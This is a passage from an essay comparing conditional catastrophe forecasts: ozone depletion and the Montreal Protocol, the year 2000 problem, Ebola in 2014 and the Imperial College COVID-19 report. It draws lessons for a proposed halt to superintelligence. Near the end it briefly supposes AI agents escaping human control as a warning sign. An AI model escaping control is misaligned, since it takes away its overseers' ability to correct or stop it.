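In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in Nature about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

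The warning applied only if people kept releasing CFCs, and estimates of the ozone loss kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone (range 2% to 20%). Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. By the early 1980s the danger looked smaller than it had in the 1970s.

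Then, in May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had dropped by more than a third in about a decade. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The models had left out reactions on ice clouds in the polar stratosphere, which make chlorine far more destructive. Forecasters had identified the cause correctly but badly underestimated its effect in Antarctica.

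In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet fully established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The strongest evidence came from measurements taken that month by an aircraft flying through the hole.

Several things made agreement easier:

- **Measurable damage.** Instruments could detect the loss of ozone while most of the layer was still there, so governments didn't have to rely on a model alone.
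- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply.
- **Substitutes.** Manufacturers could develop other gases for refrigerators and foam. DuPont had opposed regulation, but it came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements.
- **A treaty that members could tighten.** Scientists reviewed the evidence regularly. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996.

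The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, while poorer members got extra time to switch and, from 1990, financial help. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Air measurements could also reveal cheating. After about 2012, monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again within a few years.

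Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, assuming that production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By then the midday summer sun would burn skin in Washington in about five minutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that the world would be about 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century without the treaty than with it, partly because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases and partly because ultraviolet light would damage plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

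These figures probably exaggerate what the treaty prevented, because they are based on the assumption that people would have kept making more CFCs every year even as ozone loss became dangerous. A later ban seems more likely than no ban, but it would have come after much more damage, and CFCs stay in the air for decades. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

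Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, another ozone researcher. They got credit for preventing most of the damage they had warned of, because the ozone hole showed everyone that the danger was real before the treaty removed it. MIRI doesn't expect a similar warning with superintelligence, since it thinks the first unmistakable damage would be fatal.

### The year 2000 problem

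Many early programs stored a year as two digits to save memory. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1935 would get 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 and 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. In 1993 the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager warned of the consequences in a Computerworld article called "Doomsday 2000". The economist Edward Yardeni later put the chance of a global recession at 70%.

De Jager's warning was conditional, since he wanted companies to repair their programs. They did, and the research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion.

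Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. For a few hours the US military could not process information from some of its spy satellites. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. No recession followed that year.

A result like this is hard to judge because it could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger was never large, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. But some countries had done much less than others, which allows a rough comparison. Italy started late, and Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little. The US State Department was worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours before the new year. Those countries also had few serious problems.

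In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin concluded from such comparisons that much of the spending was unnecessary. Evidence from within the United States is similar. By September 1999 only 28% of American schools had their most important computer systems ready, and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing, yet neither group suffered widespread failures. It would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

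The comparison is imperfect because Russian businesses depended less on computers than American ones and could more easily go back to paper. Countries that started late could also copy repairs that others had paid for, and a software company that fixed its product for American customers fixed it for Italians too. A school can manage for a week without its payroll program, but a bank or power company may not manage that long without its critical systems. The evidence suggests that it was sensible to repair the most critical systems but not to check nearly everything in advance.

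De Jager wrote in 1999 that programmers had prevented the worst failures. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that he and other consultants had exaggerated for profit, and the programmers who had found and fixed real faults got little thanks.

### Ebola in 2014

By September 2014 Ebola was spreading quickly in West Africa. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone, where reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days and every 30 to 40 days respectively. If nobody did more and people didn't change their behaviour, they calculated, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. They thought the true number of cases was about 2.5 times the reported number:

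550,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.4 million

The same report also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and if families buried the dead safely.

By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000 reported cases, which was 29 times too high, though many people used the 1.4 million figure instead. In November, Nature ran the headline "Models overestimate Ebola cases". The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers replied in the same journal that the projections were meant to show what would happen without a stronger response and had helped to bring one about.

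The forecasts may have helped, but the timing makes this uncertain. President Obama announced that he was sending up to 3,000 troops a week before the CDC published its report. Liberia's new cases were falling by October, before most of the American treatment centres opened, and the 11 centres built by the US military treated only 28 Ebola patients. Liberians had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, mostly because they could see people dying around them. It was therefore unrealistic from the start to assume that behaviour would stay the same, and a conditional forecast is of limited use if its condition almost certainly won't hold.

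### The Imperial College report

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a similar calculation for COVID-19. If governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour, which they called unlikely, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They expected 81% of people to catch the virus and about 0.9% of those infected to die. With a British population of about 65 million, this gives roughly

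65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

deaths, close to the figure from their more detailed model.

The report estimated that isolating the sick and protecting the old would only halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. To prevent more deaths, governments would have to keep most people apart, on and off, until there was a vaccine. Britain ordered people to stay at home a week later. The report influenced that decision, though ministers had also seen Italian hospitals overflow.

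On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000 now that the government had acted. Some critics wrongly accused him of cutting his forecast from 500,000 to 20,000 in nine days; the two numbers described different policies. The forecast of 20,000 was clearly too optimistic, since more than 40,000 people died in the first wave alone.

One of the report's main assumptions could be checked, even though its scenario of doing nothing was never tried. Antibody tests suggested that about 6% of adults in England had caught the virus by July 2020 and that about 0.9% of those infected had died, the rate Ferguson's team had assumed.

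Sweden is a rough test of whether governments needed to order people to stay at home. A country of Sweden's size would have had about 81,000 deaths at the rate Imperial forecast for no action. Sweden never had a general lockdown, and about 10,000 people there died of COVID-19 in 2020. But Sweden limited gatherings and closed schools for older pupils, and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily, so its death toll doesn't test Imperial's forecast for no action. Norway, with about half as many people and stricter early rules, had fewer than 500 deaths. These figures suggest that voluntary caution prevents many deaths and rules can prevent more.

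Ferguson left the government's scientific advisory group in May 2020, after a newspaper revealed that he had broken the lockdown rules. Critics attacked the quality of his team's computer code, though an independent researcher reproduced the report's results. He remained a prominent epidemiologist, but opponents of lockdowns still associate him with exaggeration.

### How the forecasts aged

| Forecast | Conditional? | Action that followed | Outcome | Forecasters' later standing |
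|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | No, for the 1970s | Coercive programmes in some countries, and better crops for other reasons | 4–5 million famine deaths instead of hundreds of millions | Scientific honours, public ridicule |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Yes | Little of what it recommended | Too early to judge | Disputed |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Yes | Spray-can bans, then a worldwide treaty | Serious damage, now slowly healing | Nobel Prize |
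| Year 2000 problem, 1993 | Yes | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Few failures, even where people spent little | Suspicion of hype |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Foreign aid, safer care and burials | About 19,000 reported cases instead of 550,000 | Criticism for overestimating |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Lockdowns and voluntary caution | Far fewer deaths than with no action | Divided, partly by politics |

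People acted effectively when they knew what to do and could see fairly soon whether it was working. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged ozone, programmers could correct the way software handled dates, and families could change how they buried their dead. Stopping economic growth or persuading the whole world to have fewer children is much harder, and the benefits take decades to appear. Fixing computers was easier than protecting the ozone layer in one respect, because each company benefited from its own repairs even if its rivals made none.

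A halt to superintelligence would share some of the ozone treaty's advantages. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and members could tighten limits on computing power over time. But no substitute offers all the benefits expected from superintelligence, and governments would have to agree without evidence as clear as the ozone hole. Escaped AI agents may partly serve as such evidence, though of lost control rather than of extinction.

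Ehrlich damaged his public reputation most by predicting a specific disaster for the next decade and saying nothing could prevent it. A conditional forecast is easier to defend, but it didn't protect Meltzer or Ferguson from readers who remembered only the largest number. Publishing the forecast for inaction beside the one for the recommended policy, with equal prominence, probably helps. Including an assumption that others can check, such as the share of infected people who die, also helps.

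Efforts to protect the ozone layer succeeded without certain forecasts. Estimates of ozone loss rose and fell for a decade, and scientists published the lower figures even though these weakened the case for a treaty. When they later reported that the damage was worse than expected, governments had reason to believe them.

These cases are a biased sample because they are all famous. People remember Ehrlich because he was badly wrong, and the Montreal Protocol because it worked so well. They mostly forget the warnings nobody heeded, the false alarms that faded within a month, and the small dangers that engineers removed. The six cases also differ in too many ways to separate the effect of a forecast's wording from that of cheap substitutes or good luck. A fairer study would collect every public forecast of catastrophe made in, say, the 1970s, record its wording before looking at the outcome,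 and count how many led to action and how many came true.
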